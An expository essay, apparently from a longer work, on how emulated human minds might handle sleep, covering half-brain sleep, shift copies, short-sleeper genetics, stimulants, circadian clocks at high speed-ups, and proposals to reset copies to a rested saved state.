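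Suppose an engineer made an emulation's hemispheres take turns, and each still needed eight hours of sleep per subjective day. One hemisphere or the other would be asleep for 16 hours, and both would be awake for only eight. If the half-awake emulation worked at a fraction q of its normal rate, a day would yield

8 + 16q

hours' worth of normal work, compared with 16 hours for an emulation that sleeps normally. The operator would gain only if q were above one half.

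An emulated mind would probably do most skilled work less well with one hemisphere resting, because human hemispheres are poor substitutes for each other. In most people, the left hemisphere handles most of language, and the right does more to direct attention in space. Before some brain operations, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes, and if that hemisphere handles language, the patient usually stops speaking. Some children do well after losing a whole hemisphere, but the remaining one has years to take over the lost functions.

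The hemispheres are also hard to separate. About 200 million nerve fibres connect them, so slow waves from the sleeping hemisphere could disturb the waking one. Cutting the connection in software would prevent this, but the waking hemisphere would then lose access to information stored only in the sleeping one.

Resting smaller regions is difficult because the ones that most need rest are likely to be the ones the work depends on. Rattenborg notes that a region sleeps more deeply the more the animal has used it. An operator could easily rest parts of the visual cortex while the emulation thinks with its eyes closed, but this might do little good. Replaying memories also requires precise timing between the hippocampus, thalamus and cortex, so one region can't do it alone.

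Perhaps a brain could carry out the functions of sleep while fully awake. The energy allocation hypothesis, which Rattenborg describes, holds that animals can do this but that sleeping normally saves energy. An emulation with spare computing power wouldn't need to save that energy. But some of these functions seem to depend on slow waves, which interfere with waking performance.

Fast emulations also have less reason than dolphins to keep part of the brain awake, because many outside tasks could wait while the whole brain sleeps. At k = 1,000, eight hours of sleep takes 29 seconds of outside time, and a four-second nap like a penguin's takes 4 milliseconds.

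### Working in shifts with a copy

When a job requires someone to be awake at all times, using copies is safer than half-brain sleep. With three copies on staggered schedules, each awake for 16 hours and asleep for eight, two would always be working. Each copy would get a full night's sleep and use its whole brain while awake.

But from their first shift onwards, the copies would have different memories. Ideally, the operator would merge them into one mind that remembered everything. No one knows how to do this, and the problem appears even in a single simplified neuron. Suppose the neuron has two inputs. It multiplies each active input by the strength of its synapse and adds the results. Both strengths start at zero. Copy A learns to output 1 when both inputs are active, and copy B learns to output 2 when only the first is active.

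| Version of the neuron | Synapse strengths | Both inputs active (correct answer 1) | First input only (correct answer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy B | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes added together | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Changes averaged | 1.25 and 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| One neuron taught both lessons | 2 and −1 | 1 | 2 |

Each copy gets its own lesson right, but adding or averaging the changes in the two copies produces a neuron that gets both lessons wrong. A neuron that learned both lessons could get both right, but it would need connection strengths that neither method produces.

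In a whole brain, the copies might also grow different synapses, or use the same hippocampal neuron in memories of different places. Engineers sometimes average artificial networks that began with the same weights, and this tends to work best when the networks have not changed much. Merging copies after every shift might be easier than merging them after a year, but nobody has tried it on anything like a human memory.

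Until someone solves this, copies would have to pass on their work through notes and conversation, as people do, or restart from a shared saved state and lose what they had learned. Notes would work well for monitoring, where the next copy needs to know only what has happened and what to watch. They would work much less well for a long research problem, because the next copy would have to relearn ideas that the sleeping one had spent weeks developing.

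## Can the need for sleep be reduced?

Copies that work in shifts each still need a full night's sleep, so an operator could get more work from every copy by reducing that need. Some people seem to do well on four to six hours a night, and several drugs keep tired people alert. But a drug can make people feel less sleepy without reducing how much sleep they need.

In the two-process model, someone who sleeps eight hours a night has a sleep pressure of 0.62 at bedtime. Someone who sleeps six hours could have the same bedtime pressure if it built up with a time constant of about 22 hours instead of 18.2, or very nearly the same if six hours of sleep cleared almost all of it. Either change would lower the need for sleep, at least as the model measures it.

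A drug that masks sleepiness does not reduce the underlying sleep pressure. After 40 hours awake, sleep pressure is 0.90. If a drug blocked 31% of that pressure's effect on the brain, the person would feel about as sleepy as at a normal bedtime. The pressure would still be 0.90, and they would feel its full effect when the drug wore off.

### Families of short sleepers

The first gene linked to natural short sleep was DEC2, which helps run the circadian clock. *The Transcriptional Repressor DEC2 Regulates Sleep Length in Mammals* (He, Jones and colleagues, 2009) describes a family in which two people carried a rare variant of the gene. According to *Scientific Portrayal*, a Davidson College student's summary of the paper, the two carriers averaged 6.25 hours of sleep a night and their relatives 8.06.

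Ying-Hui Fu, who led that work, and Louis Ptáček, both at the University of California, San Francisco, then found more such families. *A rare mutation of β1-adrenergic receptor affects sleep/wake behaviors* (Shi, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant in ADRB1, the gene for a receptor that responds to noradrenaline. *NPSR1 variant linked to less sleep in people* (Makowski) covers a variant in NPSR1 found in two members of one family. *Some Twist of Molecular Circuitry Fast Forwards Overnight Sleep Hours* reviews the evidence on GRM1, which came from two families. *The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2025) links a fifth gene, SIK3, to short sleep in one woman.

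In each case, researchers put the variant into mice to see whether they slept less. The mouse figures in the table come from the review *Total Wake*, ScienceAlert, and *Cause area short sleeper genes*, a forum post by someone who describes Fu as something of a friend.

| Gene | Short sleepers with the variant | Their sleep per night | Sleep saved per day in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC2 | Two in one family | 6.25 hours | About 1 hour |
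| ADRB1 | Six in one family | 4–6 hours | 55 minutes |
| NPSR1 | Two in one family | 4–6 hours | 71 minutes |
| GRM1 | Members of two families | 4–6 hours | 25 minutes |
| SIK3 | One woman | 6.3 hours | About 30 minutes |

The woman with the SIK3 variant believed she needed only three hours of sleep a night. The Jerusalem Post reports that a movement monitor recorded an average of 6.3 hours. Any figure based on short sleepers' own estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

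### Less need, or a stronger push to stay awake?

Sleeping less does not prove that a person or a mouse needs less sleep. *Recent advances in understanding the genetics of sleep* explains that DEC2 normally limits the production of orexin, a chemical that keeps the brain awake. The variant seems to weaken this control, so carriers may just have a stronger drive to stay awake. *The new science of sleep* points out that this would not explain why they need less sleep. The mechanism is also unsettled. If the variant worked only by weakening DEC2, removing the gene should also shorten sleep, but Scientific American reports that mice without it slept slightly more.

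The NPSR1 mice are better evidence of a lower need for sleep, because researchers tested their memory. According to *Neuropeptide S modulation of learning and memory*, sleep deprivation did less harm than usual to their memory of a place where something unpleasant had happened. However, *Roles of Neuropeptide S in Anesthesia, Analgesia, and Sleep* states that rodents with mutations in this receptor slept less but still required sleep.

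The enzyme SIK3 is overactive in the Sleepy mice, and the short sleeper's variant makes it less active. Fight Aging!'s *Another Mutation Causing a Need for Little Sleep* (2025) quotes the finding that mice with this variant slept less but had stronger slow waves. Each hour of sleep may have been more restorative for them. But slow waves also strengthen when an animal is short of sleep, so the mice could instead have always been a little tired.

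### What happens outside the families

In *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants* (2022), Weedon, Jones and colleagues started with the reported variants rather than with short sleepers. They searched the genes of 191,929 people in four large population studies for these variants, then checked how long the carriers slept.

In the largest study, the UK Biobank, 69 people carried the ADRB1 variant. They reported an average of 7.1 hours of sleep, against 7.2 for non-carriers, and none slept four hours or less. The upper end of a rough 95% interval is a saving of about 20 minutes a night. Fifteen of the carriers had usable data from wrist monitors, and even the shortest sleeper among them averaged 6 hours 53 minutes. The ten carriers of the DEC2 variant reported an average of 7.3 hours. Even with so small a sample, the interval rules out an average saving of much more than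 40 minutes, whereas the family difference was nearly two hours. The 67 people with one of the GRM1 variants also slept about as long as everyone else. Nobody in the sample had the NPSR1 variant, which only one person in four million carries, according to UCSF's *New gene helps explain why some people need less sleep* (2019). SIK3 was not yet among the known short-sleep genes.

A family study can point to the wrong variant because relatives share many other variants and habits. Suppose a mother with 100 rare variants is a short sleeper, and so is one of her daughters. The daughter will inherit about 50 of the variants. If three other children sleep normally, about six of those 50 will be missing from all three by chance. Each of the six then fits the family's sleep pattern, even if the short sleep comes from shared habits or from many common variants with small effects.

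A variant might also work only in combination with other genes. Researchers who pick a family because its members sleep very little will tend to pick one in which several influences shorten sleep, and then credit the variant with their combined effect. In an example from Weedon and colleagues, early research suggested that a PER3 variant shifted the timing of people's sleep by 4.2 hours, but in the UK Biobank the shift was about eight minutes.

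The same data showed that people with a broken copy of PER2, another clock gene, slept about 57 minutes earlier than others. This counts against one possible defense of the family studies, that big surveys measure sleep too crudely. Another is that jobs and alarm clocks hide how much sleep people need, but no short sleepers appeared when the monitor data were restricted to weekends. Large surveys often miss rare variants, but that objection fails here because Weedon and colleagues checked for these specific variants.

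They caution that their results can't show whether a variant causes short sleep in the family where it was found. The mouse experiments suggest that the variants have some effect. The most likely reading is that some people really are natural short sleepers, but that none of these variants is enough to turn an average person into one.

### Is there a hidden cost?

Natural short sleepers appear unusually healthy. Dong, Ptáček and Fu (2023), in *Mutant β1-adrenergic receptor improves REM sleep and ameliorates tau accumulation*, state that natural short sleepers rarely suffer from age-related diseases. They found that a short-sleep variant of the ADRB1 gene reduced the build-up of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, in mice prone to that build-up. *A familial natural short sleep mutation promotes healthy aging and extends lifespan* reports that flies with a short-sleep mutation live longer.

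The human evidence is partly circular. A natural short sleeper is usually defined as someone who sleeps four to six hours with no ill effects, so anyone who becomes ill or forgetful no longer counts as one. Short sleepers' feeling fine is also weak evidence, because people whose sleep has been restricted for weeks often feel fine too.

A convincing study would recruit carriers by their genes, before anyone knew how they slept or how healthy they were, and compare them with siblings who lack the variant. It would record their brain waves at home for weeks and test vigilance, new learning, response to feedback and emotional control. Then it would let them sleep as long as they liked for a week or more, as Motomura's group did to uncover unnoticed sleep debt. If the carriers slept no longer and scored no better, a hidden debt would be unlikely.

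The closest thing so far to evidence of a reduced need for sleep comes from a single pair of twins. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* reports that the twin with a different DEC2 variant slept less, had fewer vigilance lapses during a period without sleep, and needed less recovery sleep afterwards. A lower need for sleep should produce these results, but one pair of twins isn't enough to establish it.

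### Stimulants

Caffeine, amphetamine and modafinil keep people awake in different ways. Caffeine occupies adenosine receptors without activating them, so adenosine has less effect even as it accumulates. Amphetamine enters the neurons that make dopamine and noradrenaline and drives these chemicals out, partly by making the transporters that normally recover them run backwards. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter, which leaves more dopamine outside the cell. It may act on other systems too, but mice bred without that transporter don't respond to it.

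These drugs restore alertness and reaction time well, but their effect on judgement is much less reliable. In 2012 William Killgore and his colleagues reported an experiment in which people stayed awake for about two days and then took caffeine, amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs improved vigilance, but none improved choices in the Iowa Gambling Task. Some of the drugs helped on some related tests of planning and mental flexibility. The gambling result fits Whitney's evidence of feedback blunting.

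An emulation on a simulated stimulant might pass a vigilance test while making poor decisions, so its operator would lose the most convenient warning of sleep loss.

Modafinil may also impair people's ability to judge their own performance. In a 1997 study by Canadian military researchers Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau, 41 military volunteers did mental tasks through 64 hours without sleep and judged how well they were doing. At three points they took 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of amphetamine or a placebo. The modafinil group overestimated their performance, most clearly two to four hours after a dose, but the amphetamine and placebo groups did not.

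Baranski and Pigeau compared people's judgments of their own performance with their actual performance, which the large studies of short nights did not do. Still, each group had only about 14 people, and 300 mg is more than the usual daily dose of 200 mg, so the result may not apply to everyone who takes the drug. Overconfidence would be worse for an operator than sleepiness, because a sleepy emulation may ask somebody to check its work.

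### Orexin agonists

Orexin agonists are a newer type of drug that acts on the brain's own wake signal. Neurons in the hypothalamus release orexin, which excites the cells that keep the brain awake and stops it slipping between waking and sleep. In narcolepsy type 1, these neurons have died, so people with the disease are very sleepy by day and can suddenly lose muscle strength when they laugh. An orexin agonist activates orexin's receptor in place of the missing orexin.

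*Oveporexton Improves Wakefulness and Cataplexy in Narcolepsy Type 1* (Grossi, 2026) describes two twelve-week trials of one such drug in 273 patients. The main test measured how long they could stay awake in quiet conditions, where 20 minutes or more is normal. In one trial, patients taking 2 mg twice a day stayed awake 17.6 minutes longer than before, while those on a placebo fell asleep slightly sooner than before. In the other trial, the gain was 19.8 minutes, and 69% of treated patients reached the normal range, compared with none on placebo.

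These are large effects. Many patients could probably tell that they were taking the real drug, which may have led them to overstate how much less sleepy they felt, but this knowledge is unlikely to explain such a big change in a timed test. The manufacturer, Takeda, funded the trials. More than half of the treated patients had insomnia, although for most it passed within a week.

The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, approved oveporexton (brand name Orzeyful) on 5 August 2026 for adults with narcolepsy type 1. WVXU's *New drug takes aim at root cause of narcolepsy* (2026) reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration then placed it in Schedule IV, a class of controlled drugs that includes modafinil. Kuntz's *Oveporexton Now Available* (2026) says it was on sale by prescription by 12 November.

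None of this shows that healthy people could do without sleep. One trial participant told WVXU that narcolepsy felt like having been awake for 72 hours, but people with narcolepsy type 1 typically sleep about as much in 24 hours as anyone else. They feel exhausted because they lack orexin signalling, which the drug replaces. A healthy person who has been awake for 72 hours has a working orexin system but has actually gone without sleep. More orexin signalling might keep that person awake, but there is no reason to expect it to store their memories or rebalance their synapses.

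The trials also didn't ask anyone to sleep less. To find out whether the drug lowers the need for sleep, researchers would have to give it to healthy people while they sleep short nights for several weeks and compare their learning and judgement with those of people who slept normally.

### Options for an emulation

The least invasive option is to scan a natural short sleeper. Nobody would have to understand the mechanism, as long as the emulation reproduced it. The gain is modest. Someone who needs 6.3 hours has about 11% more waking time than someone who needs eight, and a true five-hour sleeper has about 19% more. Very few people qualify, so a project that insisted on one might have to accept a less trustworthy or less able volunteer, and the extra waking time would not justify that.

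Short sleepers' advantage might also not carry over to emulations. According to UCSF, Fu suspects that carriers of the NPSR1 variant clear waste from the brain more efficiently during sleep. An emulation has no such waste. If that is how short sleepers save time, an emulated short sleeper might still need as much sleep as anyone else to process memories.

A second option is to simulate a drug. In an emulation detailed enough to include adenosine, an operator could block the adenosine receptors precisely and end the effect instantly. A coarser emulation would have no such receptors, but its designer could turn down sleepiness directly. Both methods hide sleepiness without removing the need for sleep. They could help an emulation finish an urgent task in a few subjective hours if it slept afterward, but using them to run for weeks would be dangerous.

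The third option is to alter a receptor or enzyme permanently, but it is hard to tell whether this would reduce the need for sleep or only the signs of it. *Nuts and bolts of the salt-inducible kinases (SIKs)* describes an experiment in which a drug that blocks SIK3 and related enzymes reduced the chemical tags of sleep need in sleep-deprived mice and weakened their slow waves. The drug may have reduced the need itself, but weaker slow waves don't prove this. Swiss researchers have found that caffeine taken during a long period awake also weakens the slow waves of recovery sleep, and caffeine does not replace sleep. Removing the tags could also interfere with the rebalancing of synapses, and altering the enzyme would make the emulation a less exact copy of the person its operator chose to trust.

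An operator could test any such change by running the altered emulation through a long waking period, saving its state, and starting two copies, one with the original receptor or enzyme restored. Both would take tests of learning, feedback and judgement alongside a rested copy, a comparison no sleep laboratory can make. If the restored copy immediately became sleepy and did badly, the change had only been hiding the need for sleep. If both copies did as well as the rested one, the need had probably fallen, at least over that period. If both did badly but only the restored copy felt tired, the altered emulation would still need sleep but couldn't tell when.

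## How long should a day be for an accelerated mind?

If nobody can safely reduce an emulation's need for sleep, its operator has to decide when it sleeps. The best guide is the emulation's circadian clock, which would keep a day of slightly more than 24 subjective hours at any speed. Volunteers in caves and bunkers have lived on much longer days, but their circadian clocks mostly kept to about 24 hours.

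### How light resets the clock

In each cell of the circadian clock, certain genes make proteins that build up over several hours and then switch those genes off. The proteins break down, and the genes switch back on. This cycle takes about a day, even in constant darkness.

To keep this cycle in step with a real day, light has to shift the clock each day by the small difference between their lengths. Cells in the retina signal brightness to the clock. Light in the evening and early night delays the clock, and light in the late night and morning advances it. *Circadian Photoentrainment in Mice and Humans* gives the usual case of a clock with a 24.2-hour period, which has to move about 12 minutes earlier every day.

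Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon (2024), in *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period*, reduce the process to one equation:

dφ/dt = ω + B(t) · R(φ)

Here φ is the clock's position in its cycle and ω is its natural speed. B is the strength of the light signal, which is zero in the dark. R is positive when light speeds the clock up and negative when light slows it down. An emulation too coarse to include genes and proteins would have no clock of its own, but its designer could add an equation like this one and run it in subjective time.

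### A month in Mammoth Cave

The physiologist Nathaniel Kleitman wanted to know whether the daily rhythm comes from inside the body or from its surroundings. In June 1938 he and a student, Bruce Richardson, moved into Mammoth Cave in Kentucky for a month. According to Azvolinsky's *Cave Dwellers, 1938*, they lived 28-hour days, with nine hours of sleep, ten of work and nine of rest.

Kleitman's body temperature kept its old rhythm, while Richardson's moved towards the 28-hour schedule. *Timeless spaces* (Hussey, 2023) reports Kleitman's conclusion that sleep timing is a habit people can change, some more easily than others. Two subjects with different results are weak evidence. Sleep and inactivity also lower body temperature directly, so Richardson's temperature could have followed his schedule even if his body clock had not adjusted.

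### Losing track of time

In July 1962 Michel Siffre, a French cave explorer, went into an icy cavern in the Alps for two months without a watch. He telephoned his team whenever he woke, ate or went to bed, and they never told him the time. Foer and Siffre's interview *Caveman* (2008) puts his sleep-wake cycle at about 24.5 hours. His sense of elapsed time was much less accurate. When the team told him that it was 14 September, he thought it was 20 August. When he tried to count to 120 at one number per second, he took five minutes.

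Hussey reports that Siffre counted 42 days in the cave while 58 passed outside. With a 24.5-hour cycle, he would have gone through about 57 cycles, so he evidently lived days of nearly normal length but miscounted them.

Others lived much longer days. Siffre says many of his later volunteers stayed active for 36 hours and then slept for 12 to 14, which makes a day of 48 to 50 hours. He fell into this pattern twice himself during 205 days in a Texas cave in 1972, and found nothing in his diary to suggest he had noticed. These are one explorer's recollections, and *Expedition Cognition*, a review of research underground, warns that such studies had very few participants and poor controls.

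The German physiologists Jürgen Aschoff and Rütger Wever worked more systematically, first in a wartime cellar and then in a purpose-built bunker. Volunteers lived there alone for up to four weeks, cooked their own meals and usually controlled their own lights. Staff delivered supplies at random times so that their visits didn't reveal the time of day. Aschoff (1965) reports in *Circadian Rhythms in Man* that only four of the first 26 people had cycles shorter than 24 hours.

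Aschoff was a subject himself and felt sure that his days were short. On the eighth day he got up after three hours' sleep, felt that something was wrong and went back to bed. His temperature was at its lowest point, so his body clock was correct even though he had misjudged the time. When his colleagues released him on the tenth day, he was astonished to learn that he had last woken at three in the afternoon.

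### When sleep and temperature come apart

In some of these volunteers, the sleep-wake cycle separated from the temperature rhythm, which researchers call internal desynchronisation. One of Aschoff's subjects had a sleep-wake cycle of 32.6 hours and a temperature cycle of 24.7 hours, so the two realigned about every 102 hours, or roughly every three of his days. He occasionally wrote in his diary that he felt especially well, and he did so when the rhythms were aligned. Indiana Public Media's *Time Isolation* reports that some of Wever's subjects stayed awake for up to 30 hours and slept for up to 17 without realising it.

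Skeldon and Dijk show that the two-process model can produce with a single clock the pattern that Aschoff and Wever explained with two, one for temperature and one for sleep. Textbooks adopted the two-clock idea, according to *Stories from a life studying circadian rhythms and sleep*. In the two-process model, sleep pressure and its thresholds form their own cycle, and the clock can hold that cycle to one sleep a day only if the cycle's natural length is close enough to the clock's. If the cycle becomes too long, sleep stops following the clock's daily rhythm and may settle at one sleep every two days.

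It is unclear what lengthened the cycle in the caves. In the model without a clock, raising the upper threshold from 0.67 to 0.9 gives about 38 hours awake and 7 asleep, which is much less sleep than Siffre described. If sleep pressure instead rises and falls at half its normal speed, the model gives about 34 hours awake and 12 asleep. That is closer to his account, but nobody has explained why living in a cave would slow sleep pressure.

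A 48-hour day with 36 hours awake would give an operator an eighth more working time than two ordinary days with 16 hours awake in each. But each waking stretch would include a whole biological night, and people kept awake that long in sleep-deprivation studies often became anxious and had visual distortions. An emulation could also drift into such days without noticing, as Siffre did, so its virtual room should have a visible clock that shows subjective time.

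### Measuring the clock's own period

The bunker studies suggested a natural period of about 25 hours. In *Stability, precision, and near-24-hour period of the human circadian pacemaker* (1999), Charles Czeisler and his colleagues used a method called forced desynchrony to show that this estimate was too high.

The researchers had 24 people live for about a month without time cues and go to bed four hours later each day, on a 28-hour schedule like Kleitman's. The body clock can't follow a day that long, so it runs at its own pace. Six 28-hour days make exactly a week, so over each week the light falls almost evenly across the clock's cycle, and the light's delaying and advancing effects should roughly cancel. The researchers also kept the lights very dim. They tracked the clock by measuring body temperature and the hormones melatonin and cortisol.

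The average period was 24.18 hours. It was the same in men in their twenties and in people in their sixties and seventies. Nearly 90% of individual results were between 24.00 and 24.35 hours.

People in the bunkers had switched their own lights on and off. They tended to stay up under light that moved their clocks later, then sleep in the dark through the hours when light would have moved their clocks earlier. One of Czeisler's subjects, who lived under both arrangements, had a period of 24.3 hours on the forced schedule and 25.1 hours when he chose his own bedtimes under brighter lamps. Aschoff had suggested this explanation in 1965, after finding that birds that controlled their own light also had longer cycles, but he lacked the data to test it.

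The newer figure may be slightly too short. Usmani and colleagues compare an average of 24.15 hours in forced-desynchrony studies of sighted people with 24.50 hours in blind people whose body clocks run free. They suggest that even dim light speeds the clock up more than it slows it down.

The difference would matter to an emulation that kept a 24-hour schedule without light cues. If its circadian clock had a period of 24.18 hours, the clock would be 12 hours out of step with its schedule after 67 subjective days, or about 96 minutes of outside time at k = 1,000. With a period of 24.50 hours, the same shift would take 24 subjective days, or about 35 minutes outside. By then the emulation would be working during its biological night and trying to sleep during its biological day.

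### How far the clock will stretch

A day on Mars lasts 24.65 hours, and crews on short space missions have often had to live on a 23.5-hour schedule, so researchers have tested both. Wright, Hughes and colleagues (2001), in *Intrinsic near-24-h pacemaker period determines limits of circadian entrainment*, kept people in light about as dim as a candle's. The light usually kept their body clocks on a 24-hour day, but not on one of 23.5 or 24.6 hours.

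Brighter light worked in *Plasticity of the Intrinsic Period of the Human Circadian Timing System* (2007), in which Scheer, Wright and colleagues gave people about 450 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit office, for half of each waking day. Light in the second half kept their clocks on the Martian day, which requires delaying a 24.18-hour clock by about 28 minutes a day. Light in the first half kept them on the 23.5-hour day, which requires advancing it by about 41 minutes. Each schedule lasted two weeks, and a few participants' clocks were still off by 1 to 10 minutes a day. Two 45-minute exposures to bright light in the evening also worked, according to Harvard Gazette's *Getting into the rhythm of Mars* (2007).

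Much brighter light might widen the range further, but Scheer and colleagues note that nobody knows whether people could adjust to 20- or 28-hour days. Training doesn't seem to change the clock itself much. After two weeks on the Martian day, its natural period was only 0.1 hours longer than after two weeks on the short day.

### The arithmetic of a fast day

An emulation's day should stay close to 24 subjective hours, because a uniform speed-up affects its internal clock and everything else equally. In outside time, that day lasts 24 hours divided by k, the speed-up factor.

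| Speed-up factor (k) | One subjective day, in outside time | Eight hours of sleep, in outside time | A colleague's eight-hour night, in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 86.4 seconds | 28.8 seconds | 333 days |
| 10,000 | 8.6 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 9.1 years |

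At a speedup of k = 1,000, one outside day contains 1,000 subjective days, or about two years and nine months. If an outside colleague leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, the emulation waits more than seven subjective years.

If human body clocks can follow days of 23.5 to 24.65 hours, real daylight could keep an emulation's clock in step only at speeds (k) between about 0.98 and 1.03 times real time. A faster emulation needs a simulated sun whose position depends on the hours the emulation has lived through.

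The operator can make the virtual sun as bright as they like, because simulating 10,000 lux takes no more computation than simulating 10. Astronauts, by contrast, have to make do with dim light because power is limited in space. If the emulation has no simulated eyes, the designer can feed the light signal straight into its circadian clock. The bunker studies also suggest dimming the virtual room in the evening, because an emulation absorbed in its work might otherwise leave its desk lamp on and drift towards a 25-hour day.

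### Pausing for people who sleep

The operator can avoid those long waits by pausing the emulation whenever it has nothing useful to do until somebody answers. The emulation could ask a question at midnight in the outside world, be paused, and resume at eight in the morning with the answer ready and no sense of having waited.

Pausing the emulation works only if the simulated sun, body and clock stop and restart together. If the sun kept moving during the pause, the emulation would wake up with jet lag. The operator should also tell it how long the pause lasted, because its knowledge of outside events will be out of date even though it feels no gap.

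Pausing gives up some of the emulation's speed. Suppose a person reviews its work every morning. If the operator runs it for one subjective day between reviews, it works for 57.6 seconds, sleeps for 28.8 and spends the rest of the outside day paused. It would get feedback after every night's sleep and progress no faster than an ordinary employee. Running it for a subjective week between reviews takes about ten minutes and gets seven times as much done, but mistakes have seven times as long to grow. The right interval depends on how much the work needs checking. The emulation's need for sleep hardly limits the choice, because the operator can pause it at any point in its day or night.

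### Slowing the clock

Slowing only an emulation's circadian clock would lengthen its day, but it would leave the emulation short of sleep for nearly half of its waking hours and add no working time overall. At half speed, the clock would suit a 48-hour day, with 32 hours awake and 16 asleep. Sleep pressure would still rise at the normal rate, so it would pass its usual bedtime level after about 17 hours, with 15 hours of the waking day left.

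Slowing sleep pressure as well might make those hours feel easier, but the emulation would still have 32 hours of new memories and strengthened synapses to process at bedtime. Slowing those processes too would slow its learning, and slowing everything equally would be the same as lowering k.

It makes more sense to adjust the clock slightly, setting its period to exactly 24 hours so that it doesn't drift on a 24-hour schedule. The emulation might then get sleepy a little earlier in the evening than its original did, since people with shorter periods tend to sleep earlier.

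### Removing the clock

Removing the circadian clock would not remove the need for sleep. Skeldon and Dijk's version of the two-process model, with the clock switched off and the other settings left at their usual values, predicts a cycle of 22.6 hours, with 16.8 awake and 5.8 asleep. That is a larger share of time awake than normal, but a related model they describe predicts a cycle of only about five hours without the clock. Both models reproduce normal human sleep, so data from normal nights apparently aren't enough to determine how a brain would sleep without its clock.

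Animal experiments favour the shorter cycle. In 1993 Dale Edgar and his colleagues destroyed the clock in squirrel monkeys, which are active by day, like people. The monkeys could no longer stay awake for long stretches, and they slept about four hours more each day. Similar damage in rats scatters their sleep across the day and night but changes the total much less. The rats still sleep more deeply after being kept awake, so their sleep pressure works without the clock. People resemble the monkeys in relying on the clock to stay awake through the evening. An emulation without a clock might therefore do less work.

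No comparable experiment exists in people. Tumours and surgery sometimes damage the human clock and disrupt sleep, but they usually injure neighbouring parts of the hypothalamus too. Many totally blind people have a working clock that light can't reset. If they keep ordinary hours, they sleep well for a while, then sleep badly at night and feel sleepy by day, then sleep well again. With a 24.5-hour clock, this cycle takes about seven weeks. Their poor sleep comes from the mismatch between their clock and the 24-hour day, so it shows why an emulation's clock needs light, but not what would happen without a clock.

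An engineer could instead freeze the clock's output at its daytime level, so that it always promoted waking. This might prevent the drowsiness seen in the monkeys, but it would act like a permanent stimulant, and sleep pressure would still build up as usual.

A malfunctioning body clock could be worse than none. Norman Ruby's group at Stanford used a single light treatment to eliminate the daily rhythms of Siberian hamsters while leaving the clock's cells alive, and the hamsters did badly on memory tests. In 2014 the group reported that destroying the clock restored their memory, apparently because the malfunctioning cells had been interfering with the rest of the brain. If human brains work the same way, an engineer who stopped the rhythm but left the clock's neurons connected could damage an emulation's memory, even if the emulation slept as much as before.

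## Could resetting to a rested state replace sleep?

Resetting to a rested state could probably replace sleep for short jobs that don't depend on one another. The operator could give each job to a copy of a rested saved state and delete the copy before it tires. If a long project depends on remembering earlier work, each new copy has to start from a state saved after that work, which contains the tiredness as well as the memories.

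### Shulman's and Hanson's proposals

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it was most productive. Whenever a short task came up, the operator would copy that peak state, have the copy do the task, and then delete the copy to free the computer for the next task. Shulman expects this to increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

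He also thinks the method could keep an emulation's motives stable. The operator would learn a saved state's loyalties by giving its copies psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software. Every working copy would start with those loyalties, and the operator would delete each copy before experience could change them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects temporary copies called spurs to do most of the work in an economy of emulations. An emulation would make a spur at the start of a workday, and the spur would end or retire by the time the day was over. Many spurs would do a single task lasting about an hour. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) mentions working lives as short as a few minutes, followed by a long retirement at a slow, cheap speed. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses the chance to learn from their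 tasks. He also expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At that rate, a 16-hour day would give the operator about 190 saved states to choose from.

*Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post on Hanson's book, gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. The emulated surgeon sleeps once, and the operator saves a copy in that rested state. When a working copy starts to tire, it finishes its current operation and a fresh copy does the next, so one night's sleep is enough for an unlimited number of operations.

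### How much computing would it save?

Hanson assumes that emulations work about 12 hours per subjective day and spend the other 12 on sleep and leisure, which use just as much computing. Each hour of work therefore takes two hours of computing, compared with one for a copy that only works. The copy saves less computing when compared with an emulation that sleeps for eight hours and works for the other 16, which needs 1.5 hours of computing per hour of work.

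Avoiding ordinary workday fatigue adds little to the saving. *Book Review* quotes Hanson's figures that mental performance drops by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. At those rates, a worker needs a one-minute break for every ten minutes of work. A copy that runs for an hour can skip the breaks, but it works about 3% below its best on average, so the saving rises from a factor of 2 to about 2.1. To reach a factor of 3, a copy of the peak state would have to get about 40% more done per hour than the same person on an ordinary working day.

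Nobody knows whether a person's best hour is much better than their average one. Shulman cites Van Dongen's experiment on short nights and a study of medical errors during very long shifts, but these show how much worse people get when they lack sleep, not how much a well-rested person would gain from always being at their peak.

Copies also need time to learn what their task is. The table assumes that each one spends its first half-hour reading instructions.

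| Length of run | Useful work | Computing per hour of useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 2.00 hours |
| 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.14 hours |
| 12 hours | 11.5 hours | 1.04 hours |
| 24 hours | 23.5 hours | 1.02 hours |

With that much preparation, hour-long copies cost as much as Hanson's ordinary worker. The operator can avoid this by briefing one copy, saving its state, and starting many others from that state. The table also shows that long runs save almost nothing. *Book Review* imagines copies that work for 24 hours before deletion, but the last eight hours, which are past their normal bedtime, would reduce the cost by only about 2%.

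### The case for reset

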